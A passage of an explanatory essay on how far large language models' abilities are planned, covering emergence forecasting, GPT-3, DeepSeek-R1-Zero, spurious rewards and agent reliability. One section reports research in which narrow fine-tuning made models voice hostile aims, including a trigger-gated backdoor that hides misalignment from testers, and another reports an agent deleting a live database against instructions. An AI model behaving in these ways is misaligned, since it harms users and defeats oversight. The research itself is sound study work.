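Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation gives more reason for hope, because a score that gives partial credit should rise long before the model can do the whole task. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes PassUntil, a method that builds on this idea and can measure very small success rates precisely enough to predict a larger model's results. Unplanned abilities are harder to track this way because somebody has to write the test. GPT-3's makers could track its addition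 because they had thought of asking it to add. Nobody can watch for gradual progress towards a skill nobody has thought of, and a test chosen after the skill appears gives no warning.

According to Zhao and colleagues, a forecast has to be a probability, and a single run provides little evidence about it. If one large model fails a test, the recipe's true success rate could still be 95 per cent, since that rate would produce a failure in about one run in twenty. Even if ten runs all fail, the rate could be as high as 26 per cent, which would produce ten straight failures about one time in twenty. A developer who tests one model and then trains another from the same recipe therefore has to test the new one too. Similarly, a rival who copies a published recipe exactly may not get the ability that made the original model famous.

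Random variation between training runs can also give early warning of an ability. If a small model has a 5 per cent chance of gaining the ability, a developer who trains 59 of them has a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. That could happen long before a typical model of that size, or the developer's one large model, shows any sign of it. Small models are cheap enough to train in these numbers, but the method works only above the minimum capacity and requires a test for the ability. Researchers can also fine-tune small models on the task, a method that the same review of forecasting methods attributes to Charlie Snell and others. Fine-tuning makes the jump occur at smaller model sizes, and researchers use the amount of the shift to estimate the size at which it will occur without fine-tuning.

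It may even be possible to predict when an ability will appear within a single training run. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), an independent researcher's study of 30 tiny two-layer models, found that attention heads that look at the previous token formed before the models could continue repeated patterns. When those heads formed predicted when each model would gain the ability, typically 975 steps ahead, or about 15 per cent of the training. But in an artificial language where looking at the previous token was useful for another reason, the same signal gave a false alarm in all ten runs where Howe had prevented the model from gaining the ability. A combination of two signals gave no false alarms. Howe could find that combination because researchers had already worked out how these models continue patterns, which nobody has done for most abilities of large models.

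## How much of today's models was planned

Developers' papers from the time show which abilities they expected, which they found by accident, and which they then worked to improve. How much was planned varies by ability, even within the same model.

### What GPT-3's makers set out to test

People often cite GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, as a model that surprised its makers. Its best-known ability is in-context learning, or picking up a task from examples in the prompt. For example, if a user types a few English words with their French translations and then a new English word, the model supplies the French. Its parameters don't change, so it keeps nothing from the examples once the user starts a new prompt.

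In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) explain that they deliberately trained GPT-3 to find out whether in-context learning improves with scale. OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-2, could already learn in context, but badly, scoring only 4 per cent on one test of factual questions and more than 35 points below the best system on another test. Since the loss falls smoothly as models grow, they thought in-context learning might improve in a similar way. They trained a model with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and seven smaller ones for comparison.

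"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-3, tested models with no examples, with one, and with as many as would fit in the prompt, usually 10 to 100. On a trivia quiz, the largest model got 64.3 per cent right with no examples, 68.0 with one and 71.2 with many. Across 42 tests, larger models tended to gain more from the examples. The team designed some tasks to test quick learning, such as unscrambling words and using a new word after seeing one definition. They also chose to test three-digit addition, so a planned test revealed even this standard example of an emergent ability.

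Brown and colleagues did not plan how GPT-3's ability to perform tasks from a prompt would work. The training loss measured only how well the model predicted the next token. They suggested that this might be enough because text sometimes repeats the same small task, as a list of spelling corrections does, and a model that recognises the task will predict the rest of the text better. They left open whether GPT-3 learns new tasks from a prompt or recognises ones it met during training.

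### What surprised them

Dario Amodei, a former vice president of research at OpenAI, later said at a conference that some of GPT-3's abilities had surprised the company. *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators*, by Matuschak, quotes a press report of his remarks. OpenAI discovered during training that GPT-3 could speak Italian and write Python. After the release, the company learned from a user's tweet that the model could also make websites in JavaScript. Amodei said a developer has to release a model to a million people to discover some of what it can do. He worried that a company could build a model that was very good at cyberattacks and not know it.

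GPT-3 learned mostly from web pages, and the web contains plenty of Italian and Python, so predicting those pages well required learning something about both. Nobody had collected the pages to teach a model programming, though.

OpenAI discovered by accident that a language model could write code, but the skill was weak, and the company got useful results only by training a model for the task. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI gave GPT-3 164 short programming problems, and it solved none of them. They then fine-tuned a much smaller GPT model, Codex, on public code, and it solved 28.8 per cent at the first attempt. Developers now plan for coding from the start, as Open-1B's makers did when they set aside part of their data for it.

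Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, including Amodei, Brown and others who had worked on GPT-3, describe the pattern more generally in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). They argue that a developer can predict how much a larger model will improve overall but not which abilities it will gain, much as seasonal averages are easier to predict than daily weather. In one series of Google models, for example, the share of generated programs that solved a given problem hardly changed over a hundredfold increase in size, then rose from 6 to 13 per cent between 68 and 138 billion parameters.

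Users make a model's behavior harder to predict because they can type anything. The makers of AI Dungeon, a video game, fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players found ways to make it discuss any topic. This gave them access to nearly all of GPT-3's abilities, although the company had planned only a storyteller.

Ganguli and colleagues' account fits what Brown and colleagues wrote two years earlier. OpenAI expected GPT-3 to get better at picking up tasks in general, but was surprised by some of the tasks the model picked up.

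### "Discovered, not designed"

Step-by-step reasoning took longer to find. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its working before it answers, can greatly improve its mathematics without further training. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added the words "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic word problems. This raised the accuracy of a later version of GPT-3 on one set of problems from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent. The original GPT-3 had been available for nearly two years by then, and a test without such a prompt would have badly underestimated what the newer version could do.

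CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, contrasts language models with cars in an explainer on emergent abilities. Some people know how each part of a car contributes to the whole, and a mechanic can replace a broken part with an identical one. CSET concludes that the specific abilities of a new model are "discovered, not designed", and that people design only the network's simple structure and its training algorithm.

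The slogan is right about mechanisms, but it leaves out the data, which people also choose, often with a particular ability in mind. "Discovered" can also mean either finding something expected or coming across something unexpected. Astronomers discovered Neptune in 1846 by pointing a telescope at its predicted position, whereas William Herschel came across Uranus in 1781 while surveying stars. In-context learning in GPT-3 was expected, like Neptune, while the JavaScript websites were a surprise, like Uranus.

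Expecting progress is also easier than predicting how large it will be. CSET describes competitions, run by the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt, to forecast language models' scores on certain tests. In 2021 the forecasters dramatically underestimated the next year's scores, but their 2022 forecasts were much more accurate.

### Why text teaches a model to learn from examples

Researchers could deliberately train networks to learn in context years before GPT-3. They gave a network many short tasks and changed the labels in each one, so that it could succeed only by using the examples provided. GPT-3's training included no such tasks. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) tested whether ordinary features of text could have the same effect.

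The experiments used 20 drawings of each of 1,623 characters from various alphabets. A small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, received eight drawings, each followed by a number that served as its label, and then had to label a ninth. In the basic experiments, a character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could do well either by finding the same character among the eight examples or by memorising the labels, without using the examples.

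The team ran two tests to see which method a network had learned. The first used two characters that the network had never seen, with four drawings of each, and randomly labelled one character 0 and the other 1. Memory could not help, and guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The second used familiar characters with their usual labels, but the ninth character was not among the eight examples, so only memory could help.

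Chan and colleagues then varied the training data in several ways:

- **Burstiness.** Words in real text come in clusters. A surname may be absent from a thousand pages and then appear ten times on one. In the "bursty" sequences, the ninth character also appeared three times among the examples. So did a second character, which stopped the network from simply repeating the most common label. The more of these sequences the training data contained, the better the network learned from examples and the worse it memorised.
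- **Many rare items.** Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 improved learning from examples, and so did raising it to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the drawings. The ability needed both burstiness and a large number of characters.
- **Changing meanings.** A word such as "bank" means different things in different texts, but usually only one thing in any one text. Giving each character several possible labels, with only one in use in any sequence, strengthened learning from examples. More variation between drawings of the same character had a similar effect, because it hindered memorising more.

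None of these networks was good at both methods, whereas a language model can remember facts and also learn from a prompt. The team got both by making some characters much more common than others. In a Zipfian distribution, the probability of the item with rank x is

p(x) ∝ 1 / x^α

With α = 0, all items are equally common. With α = 1, the most common item appears twice as often as the second and ten times as often as the tenth. Among 12,800 characters, the top ten would then account for about 29 per cent of appearances, and the thousandth for about one in 10,000. At α = 1, the network memorised the common characters and could still learn new ones from examples, but at higher values it lost that second ability. Natural languages have an α of about 1, though Chan and colleagues warn that the best value may differ under other training conditions.

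Architecture mattered as well. Recurrent networks are an older type that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary. With the same depth and number of parameters as the transformer, they never did better than guessing on the unseen characters, whatever the hyperparameters. Transformers also failed when the data lacked burstiness or had too few characters.

This is good evidence that a broad ability can come from data and architectures that people made for other purposes. Writers produced bursty text for reasons unrelated to machine learning, and the inventors of the transformer were mainly trying to improve machine translation. However, the experiment used small networks and labelled drawings, not text and next-token prediction. Some of the networks also gained the ability to learn from examples and then lost it as training continued, so an unplanned ability may also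 disappear unintentionally. Once researchers know which features of data matter, they can arrange them deliberately, as Chan and colleagues suggest for data other than language.

### Reasoning without worked examples

A striking recent case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek presented in January 2025. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company started with a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and trained it by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. DeepSeek skipped the usual first step of fine-tuning on worked solutions because it suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model could find.

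For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. Each one earned a reward for being correct and another for following the required format. The method then compared the answers with each other:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, and the mean and standard deviation cover all 16. Training makes an answer with a positive A more likely and one with a negative A less likely. If 4 of the 16 are correct and all follow the format, each correct answer has an A of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one is correct, its A is +3.87. If all 16 are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question. The method therefore depends on a starting model that sometimes answers correctly.

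DeepSeek-V3-Base scored 15.6 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam, at the start of training. By the end, the resulting model, R1-Zero, scored 77.9 per cent. Its answers also grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens. It checked its work more often, tried other approaches, and eventually began to use the word "wait" much more. In one solution, it broke off and wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." DeepSeek presents this behaviour as the model's own development, since nobody had taught it to reconsider.

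DeepSeek had still made choices that favoured long reasoning. It prompted the model to think before answering and picked problems with clear right answers. Part of the growth also followed from the team's decision to double the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, when both scores and answer lengths jumped.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek engineered much more of the next version, R1. It first trained R1 on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, and later added a reward for staying in one language, although that reward slightly lowered R1's scores. It also trained one model to judge helpfulness, using 66,000 pairs of answers, and another to judge safety, using 106,000 labelled answers.

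### Traces in the base models

Other researchers soon asked whether R1-Zero's self-checking came from reinforcement learning or was already present in its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested the base model on 500 mathematics problems and found that it already wrote "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem". R1-Zero wrote such phrases more often, but its answers with more self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

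*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) found the ability even earlier, during pretraining. When the researchers gave partly trained models a line of reasoning that led to a wrong answer, followed by the word "Wait", the models could notice and correct the mistake. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) notes that most teams who imitated R1-Zero saw self-reflection after reinforcement learning, but one team found it before reinforcement learning had begun to change the model.

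Some evidence favours DeepSeek's account. *SRPO* (2025) reports little checking early in training and clear reflection and backtracking later. But it counted any answer containing words such as "but" or "maybe" as reflective, which is a loose measure. To avoid this problem, *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) used another language model, GPT-4o, to look for behaviours such as backtracking and verification. It found that self-checking could grow even in small models outside the Qwen family, which most of the earlier imitations had used.

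*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. In 18 cases, reinforcement learning started from a base model that hardly used the word. Accuracy on a set of 500 problems rose by a median of 42.9 points, but in 17 of the 18 cases "wait" remained almost absent, and phrases such as "hold on" and "let me check" did not replace it. One model's accuracy rose from 10.8 to 91.4 per cent, although it used "wait" only 4 times in about 2.4 million tokens. The prompt format accounted for part of the base model's low score, so the true gain was smaller.

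By contrast, 13 of 14 models trained on written-out reasoning came to use the word. In OLMo-3, an open model with a fully public training history, it appeared about 0.04 times per thousand tokens after pretraining and about 4 times after a later stage whose data included such reasoning. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate to about 12.7. R1-Zero's base model also used the word before reinforcement learning made it more common.

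Kou and colleagues also tested whether the word is a sign of real checking by planting an arithmetic mistake in a correct partial solution and letting the model continue. After reinforcement learning, OLMo-3's use of such words better distinguished flawed solutions from sound ones, but the model also used them more readily when nothing was wrong. They warn against relying on language models to judge this kind of behaviour, because an automated judge's results showed the opposite of a trend that human readers had found. This weakens the evidence from GPT-4o in *SimpleRL-Zoo*.

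DeepSeek's training used no worked examples, but it made whichever of the model's habits led to right answers much more common. Self-checking was probably one of the habits the model already had. Doing it more often can greatly improve ability, because a single uncaught error can ruin a long proof.

### When random rewards work

If reinforcement learning mainly brings out abilities a model already has, even a poor reward might improve the model. Rulin Shao and colleagues tested this in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) with Qwen2.5-Math, a model from Alibaba. Rewarding correct answers raised its score on 500 mathematics problems by 29.1 points, rewarding wrong answers by 24.1, and rewarding answers at random by 21.4. The same flawed rewards mostly failed to help models from the Llama and OLMo families.

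Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, and every answer is equally likely to receive one, so their effects should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues found one reason why they didn't. The training method limits how far a single step can change the model, which in effect favours whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tended to reason by writing computer code, even though it could not run the code. The share of answers in which it did this rose from 65 per cent before training to more than 90 per cent after, and for this model the habit was associated with higher accuracy. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly finds that random rewards mostly change how varied the model's choices are. It warns that a model with less variety can settle on a poor solution, so random rewards are no substitute for real ones.

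Some researchers suspect instead that test questions had leaked into Qwen's training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) blames this contamination for the effect. Given the first part of a test problem, Qwen could often write the rest word for word. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to particular layers of the network, where training seemed to switch the model from reasoning to recall. But the paper counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of the conclusion.

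False rewards brought out either a useful habit or memorised answers, and Qwen had acquired both in earlier training. Much of that training was deliberate, because Alibaba built Qwen2.5-Math for mathematics. An experimenter who saw only the last stage could easily mistake the result of Alibaba's planning for a spontaneous ability. The failures on Llama and OLMo show why a result from one family of models may not carry over to another.

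### Better methods or more computing

Kaplan, who helped discover the scaling laws and worked on GPT-3, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods, has dominated the growth in what models can do in recent years. This differs from the explanation that models gained their abilities mostly because developers made them bigger. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that were among the most capable in the world.

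According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's compute, and that compute is a poorer guide to progress at the frontier than people expected.

Scale still matters. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations, and 10^26 is about 300 times as many. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, partly because researchers need it to try out new methods. But scale alone can't explain the gains, because Anthropic advanced the frontier with much less computing than outsiders thought necessary. Lorica notes Anthropic's point that if governments or companies limited pretraining, developers would have a reason to get more from reinforcement learning and could use the time to find better training methods.

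Researchers who find a more efficient way to train a model have designed it only in a limited sense, because they have planned how it learns but not what mechanism it will use to prove a theorem. This is compatible with the view that AI is "grown, not crafted", since growers also improve their techniques. Kaplan's account is also compatible with Sutton's bitter lesson, provided that the new methods are general and make good use of computing power. According to IT之家, McCandlish thinks progress may speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms. People would then plan less of the learning process too, which would bring the field closer to the automatic search that Clune proposed.

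### Which meanings of "without design" the record supports

| Ability | What people chose in advance | What they found later | What they then engineered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from examples | A much larger model, to test whether the ability grows | Which features of data produce it | Training to follow instructions, so that users need fewer examples |
| Coding | Web text that happened to contain code | Python during training, JavaScript websites after release | Codex, and training data with a planned share of code |
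| Step-by-step reasoning | Nothing specific | Prompts that bring it out | Training on worked solutions and by reinforcement learning |
| Self-checking | Checkable problems and a prompt to think first | Longer answers with more checking | Readable examples and a language reward in R1 |

Coding and step-by-step reasoning are clear evidence that capabilities can arise without deliberate design in the mildest sense, which is that a model can have skills its makers did not plan. But both skills became dependable enough for wide use only after developers noticed them and trained for them.

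In-context learning is the best support for the bolder claim that general ability can come from a narrow training goal. OpenAI wanted the ability and had reason to expect it, but did not build a mechanism for it or use a loss that measured it. Chan and colleagues' results help explain how the ability could arise this way, but they also show that it depends on the data and the architecture, so a narrow goal alone is not enough.

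There is little evidence that blind search produced today's models. Gradient descent is a directed search, and people chose the architectures, the data and the rewards, often after seeing what had failed. DeepSeek's training comes closest to blind search, because the model generated its own solutions and training reinforced the ones that worked. But it started from a model already trained on a vast amount of human reasoning.

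None of these cases shows general ability arising when nobody was trying to build capable AI. The games company behind AI Dungeon wanted a storyteller and got a system that could discuss anything, but that generality came from GPT-3, which OpenAI had built to handle as many tasks as possible.

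## Whether unplanned capabilities are reliable

Players of AI Dungeon lost little when a story went off course, but an airline that lets a language model issue refunds has more to lose. It needs an ability that works on whatever customers type and keeps working after the developer updates the model. An ability can meet neither requirement even if it appears in every training run.

### Equal scores, different models

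Developers usually test a network on examples that they picked at random and held back from the training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, argued that such a test often can't tell a sound model from an unsound one. Let R(f) be the average loss of a model f on new examples of the same kind as its training data. The models that do about as well as possible form a set:

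F* = { f : R(f) ≤ R_min + ε }

Here R_min is the lowest loss that the recipe can reach, and ε is a difference too small to matter. A recipe is underspecified if it could return many different models from this set. This is a problem when those models behave differently on inputs unlike the training data, because the seed may then determine which behaviour the developer gets.

D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with a more familiar fault. One network for diagnosing skin cancer relied heavily on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Using the marks improved its score on photographs of that kind, so every rerun should learn to rely on them. When a training recipe is underspecified, a model that relies on the wrong features can score as well on the data as one that relies on the right ones, and reruns differ. A developer can distinguish the two faults by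 retraining with new seeds and testing each model on unusual inputs.

Researchers trained 50 copies of an image network on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. The copies had almost the same accuracy on the standard test of ordinary photographs, but on pixelated photographs the spread in accuracy was more than ten times as wide.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found larger differences between language models. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the starting parameters of the small final layer and the order of the training examples. On 9,815 ordinary test questions, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent, and pairs of models gave the same answer 93.1 per cent of the time on average. On these questions, the variation resembles the harmless variation that Jordan found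 on standard tests.

The team then tested the models on sentences where a shortcut fails. A model can do well on the training data by assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words, but "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On swaps like this, the models' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent, where guessing would have scored 50. On another type of sentence it ranged from 4 to 76 per cent. The models were reasonably consistent in five of the six main groups of test sentences, so the seed mattered mostly where ignoring word order gave the wrong answer.

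*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later attempt to explain the split. Researchers divided the 100 models into those that used grammar and those that treated a sentence as a bag of words, and got essentially the same division from the models' parameters. When they moved gradually from one model's parameters to another's, the loss stayed low if both models were in the same group but rose if they were in different groups. The two kinds of model were in separate regions of parameter space, yet fit the training data equally well.

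BERT is tiny by current standards, and today's leading models get the doctor and lawyer example right. The experiment still matters because all 100 models began with the same pretrained parameters, yet a short final stage of training determined whether a model used word order. The usual score did not show this difference.

### Accuracy has risen faster than reliability

AI agents face more varied inputs than BERT did, and their mistakes can have immediate consequences. In 2025 an agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database despite instructions not to. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four dimensions with twelve measures, borrowing ideas from aviation and nuclear engineering.

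| Dimension | Question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way on a repeat? | Success, types of action, order of actions, cost |
| Robustness | Does it cope with changed conditions? | Tool failures, altered data formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its confidence track its success? | Calibration, discrimination, and a Brier score that combines both |
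| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Share of tasks without a violation, severity of violations |

Calibration means an agent is right 80 per cent of the time when it reports 80 per cent confidence. Discrimination means the agent reports more confidence when it has succeeded than when it has failed.

To measure consistency of success, the team repeats each task and finds the share p of attempts that succeed. The score for the task is

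(2p − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. Imagine two agents that are both right 60 per cent of the time. One always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 40, so it scores 1. The other has a 60 per cent chance on every task and scores 0.04. People can learn which jobs to give the first agent. The second will solve nearly any task at least once in five attempts, but will get all five right only 8 per cent of the time. (With just five attempts per task, luck would raise the second agent's measured score to about 0.23 on average.)

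Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Agents using these models did 165 general tasks, such as finding facts on the web and working with files, and 26 airline customer service tasks. Each agent did every task five times. The team also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, and made tools fail at random.

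Accuracy rose substantially over the two years, but overall reliability, an average that excludes safety, rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely on the general tasks. Calibration improved noticeably and recent models broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Most models handled broken tools well, but many still did worse when the same instruction was reworded. Consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

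Some of this pattern comes from how consistency is measured. An agent that fails every task is perfectly consistent. When a newer model starts to solve hard tasks some of the time, its consistency falls even though the model has improved. The scores for broken tools and altered formats were also already close to their maximum, so the average had less room to rise. The nearly flat trend therefore understates how much more useful the newer agents are. But a customer who asks the same question twice should still get the same answer, and greater accuracy alone didn't ensure that.

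Rabanser and colleagues argue that greater capability does not guarantee reliability unless a model is always right. Two models with equal accuracy can differ greatly in reliability, because one fails on a fixed set of tasks that its users can avoid, while the other can fail on any task. They tested 15 models on two sets of tasks, with one agent program for each set, and developers have since released stronger models than any of these.

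### Ten reviews of one paper

Several studies of AI peer review, where judgements are easy to repeat, include newer models. Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland had AI models review 200 papers from a leading machine learning conference, ten times each under identical conditions. Voss (2026) reports in *56.5% Score Drift* that the steadiest model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score all ten times to 56.5 per cent of the papers. Two other OpenAI models did so for about a third of them. The title is wrong, since 56.5 per cent is the share of papers whose score did not drift.

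Ten matching reviews is a strict test. If all papers were equally easy to score consistently, a model would pass it 56.5 per cent of the time by giving its usual score in about 94 per cent of single reviews:

0.944^10 ≈ 0.56

The scores also drifted little, with all ten within one point of each other for 91.5 to 100 per cent of the papers, depending on the model. Voss thinks a reviewer who gives a paper 6 one week and 7 the next has failed at the most basic part of the job. That seems too harsh for a borderline paper, though one point can decide whether it gets in.

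Small inconsistencies matter more when a decision depends on many separate judgments. *Into the Unknown* (2026) used models to grade research that AI agents had produced, and each submission had to pass a list of separate checks. Claude Opus 5.5 was slightly more consistent than GPT-6 Astra on single checks. But it gave only 57.7 per cent of submissions the same overall grade in all four runs, compared with 86.5 per cent for Astra. One changed check can turn a pass into a fail, and Opus's judgments tended to change on the checks that decided the result. When Astra was grading, submissions more often failed other checks as well, so its inconsistencies had less effect on the overall grade.

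A reviewer can give consistent ratings that are wrong. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), the two most consistent AI reviewers, Jev and Claude Sonnet, changed their rating in only 5 and 6 per cent of repeat reviews. Jev rated 99 per cent of the 150 papers as at least a weak accept, and Sonnet only 17 per cent. At least one of them must have misjudged the standard for acceptance, and repeating its reviews would not have revealed this.

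### What further training can change

An agent that passes every test today may behave differently after its developer trains it again. Retraining is a milder version of the self-modification that worried Yudkowsky, because people choose the new training and can test the result, but it can still have surprising side effects.

The best-known example is in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), for which Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering a request for programming help with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, it sometimes said that AI should enslave people, or gave dangerous advice. On eight questions the team had selected, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, meaning they expressed harmful aims or views. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers.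 On a broader set of questions the team had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6 per cent.

In the team's control experiments, training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The effect therefore depended on the apparent intention behind the flawed code as well as the code itself. In another version, the model wrote insecure code only when the prompt contained a certain trigger, and it then gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present. Someone who tested that model without the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

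The effect was weaker in Qwen2.5-Coder, where about 5 per cent of answers to the selected questions were misaligned, and almost absent in GPT-4o mini. Even the affected models answered normally most of the time. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reviews later experiments that produced the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models using bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. It also distinguishes the effect from a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to help with a harmful request, because the altered models can still refuse such requests.

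A very small change can be enough. Some of those experiments left the model's own parameters alone and trained a rank-1 adapter, which adds to one table of parameters W a table built from two lists of numbers, a and b:

W_new = W + b·aᵀ

For a table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, the adapter has 10,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 25 million in the table. It can push the model's internal activity in only one direction. This fits the idea that fine-tuning strengthens something already in the model more than it teaches many separate bad habits.

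Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found more direct evidence for this idea in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They identified patterns of internal activity that correspond to different characters, including a toxic one. Fine-tuning on bad examples made the toxic pattern more active, and the team could increase or reduce the misaligned answers by strengthening or weakening it. On this account, the model had learned to imitate such characters during pretraining, and acting like one of them was the easiest way to predict insecure code.

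Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, examined why emergent misalignment varies so much between questions. A model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning helped to predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. Fine-tuning also shifted the activity in similar directions for the training prompts and the unrelated questions. When the team varied the learning schedule, they found no strong run that fitted the narrow data as well while behaving better in general. Another group avoided the broad change by adding a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence to the loss. Training on the narrow task alone apparently leads to the broad change, but a developer who knows about the problem can avoid it.

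Most users encounter further training as a new version of a model. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 gave each of 24 papers the same rating whether or not it was given the complete text with references and appendices. The same was true of GPT-6 Astra for all 22 papers that fitted its input limit. Changing the version had a far larger effect, and in some comparisons the newer model's acceptance rate was more than 50 percentage points lower. The newer version may well have been the better judge, but a conference that had tuned its procedures to the older one would have had to tune them again.

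### Repairing a capability after it appears

Developers can reply that further training may make unplanned capabilities reliable. They found that models could write code and then trained them to write it well.

To correct BERT's shortcut, Junghyun Min and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, added a small number of examples with the subject and object swapped to its training data. Accuracy on sentences that test word order rose from 28 to 73 per cent, with no loss on the standard test. Accuracy also improved on types of sentence that the team had not added. This supports D'Amour and colleagues' suggestion that developers can push training towards the sound models in F* without giving up accuracy.

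Emergent misalignment has also proved reversible. Wang and colleagues restored normal behaviour with further training on a few hundred harmless examples. Among agents, calibration and rule-following have improved the most. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers deliberately trained for both, but they cannot confirm it because the companies are secretive.

OpenAI presents GPT-6 Astra as the latest result of a long research programme to make models act as people intend. In a computer-use test with tasks chosen to provoke bad behaviour, Astra caused fewer misaligned outcomes than any other leading model the company tested, and fewer still with the product's extra safeguards.

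Researchers repaired BERT and the misaligned models after noticing faults they could measure. Min's team knew which sentences BERT got wrong, and Wang's team knew that their model was misaligned. The fault in Betley's model with the hidden trigger would have gone unnoticed, and so unrepaired, unless a test happened to include that trigger. Every new version also needs retesting, because the training that repairs one fault can introduce another.

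Engineers have a traditional answer to faults they can't foresee, which is to use several components and let them correct each other. This works well only if the components fail independently. Suppose n reviewers each make errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the error in their average score is

σ² · [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

Eight reviewers cut the variance to an eighth if their errors are independent, but only to 39 per cent if their errors have a correlation of 0.3, which is what two or three independent reviewers would achieve. At that correlation, adding more reviewers could not bring the variance below 30 per cent.

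Different AI models can make similar errors when they review the same paper. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller, 2026) compared panels of up to eight models from different families with the human reviewers of 1,404 conference submissions. A single model's scores agreed with the human reviewers' scores about as well as another person's did. But eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3 people, and they missed 33 to 47 per cent of the weaknesses people had raised. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers. Mueller tried six remedies, including a more varied choice of models and instructions that discouraged conformity. None restored independent judgement while also improving the panel's scores.

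Repairing a system after the fact therefore works for faults that developers can identify, but has so far worked poorly for those they can't. This is enough for many uses, because a company can limit an agent to tasks the company has tested thoroughly, but it is a weak basis for trusting a general agent with any task it might encounter.

### Whether designed software is a fair comparison

Rabanser and colleagues take their standards from systems that engineers specify in advance. American aviation regulators, for example, aim for at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. No AI agent comes close to that, but how reliable an agent needs to be depends on what it is replacing.

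Comparing an agent with ordinary software is fair when the agent takes over a job that the software could do. An airline could program its refund rules directly, and the program would give identical requests the same answer. If the airline instead uses a language model that approves the same refund request on three attempts out of five, it loses that consistency.

Nobody knows how to write a program by hand that reviews papers, so the alternative to an AI reviewer is a person. People are not very consistent either, and *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* reports a correlation of only about 0.20 between human reviewers' scores. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found that AI reviews were better than reviews by well-paid experts on every measure they could construct, even though editors and authors had judged those human reviews unusually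 good. An AI reviewer whose scores vary by a point may still improve on the existing system. Mueller's results are a reason not to replace all the human reviewers at once, since human reviewers' mistakes overlap less than those of AI reviewers.

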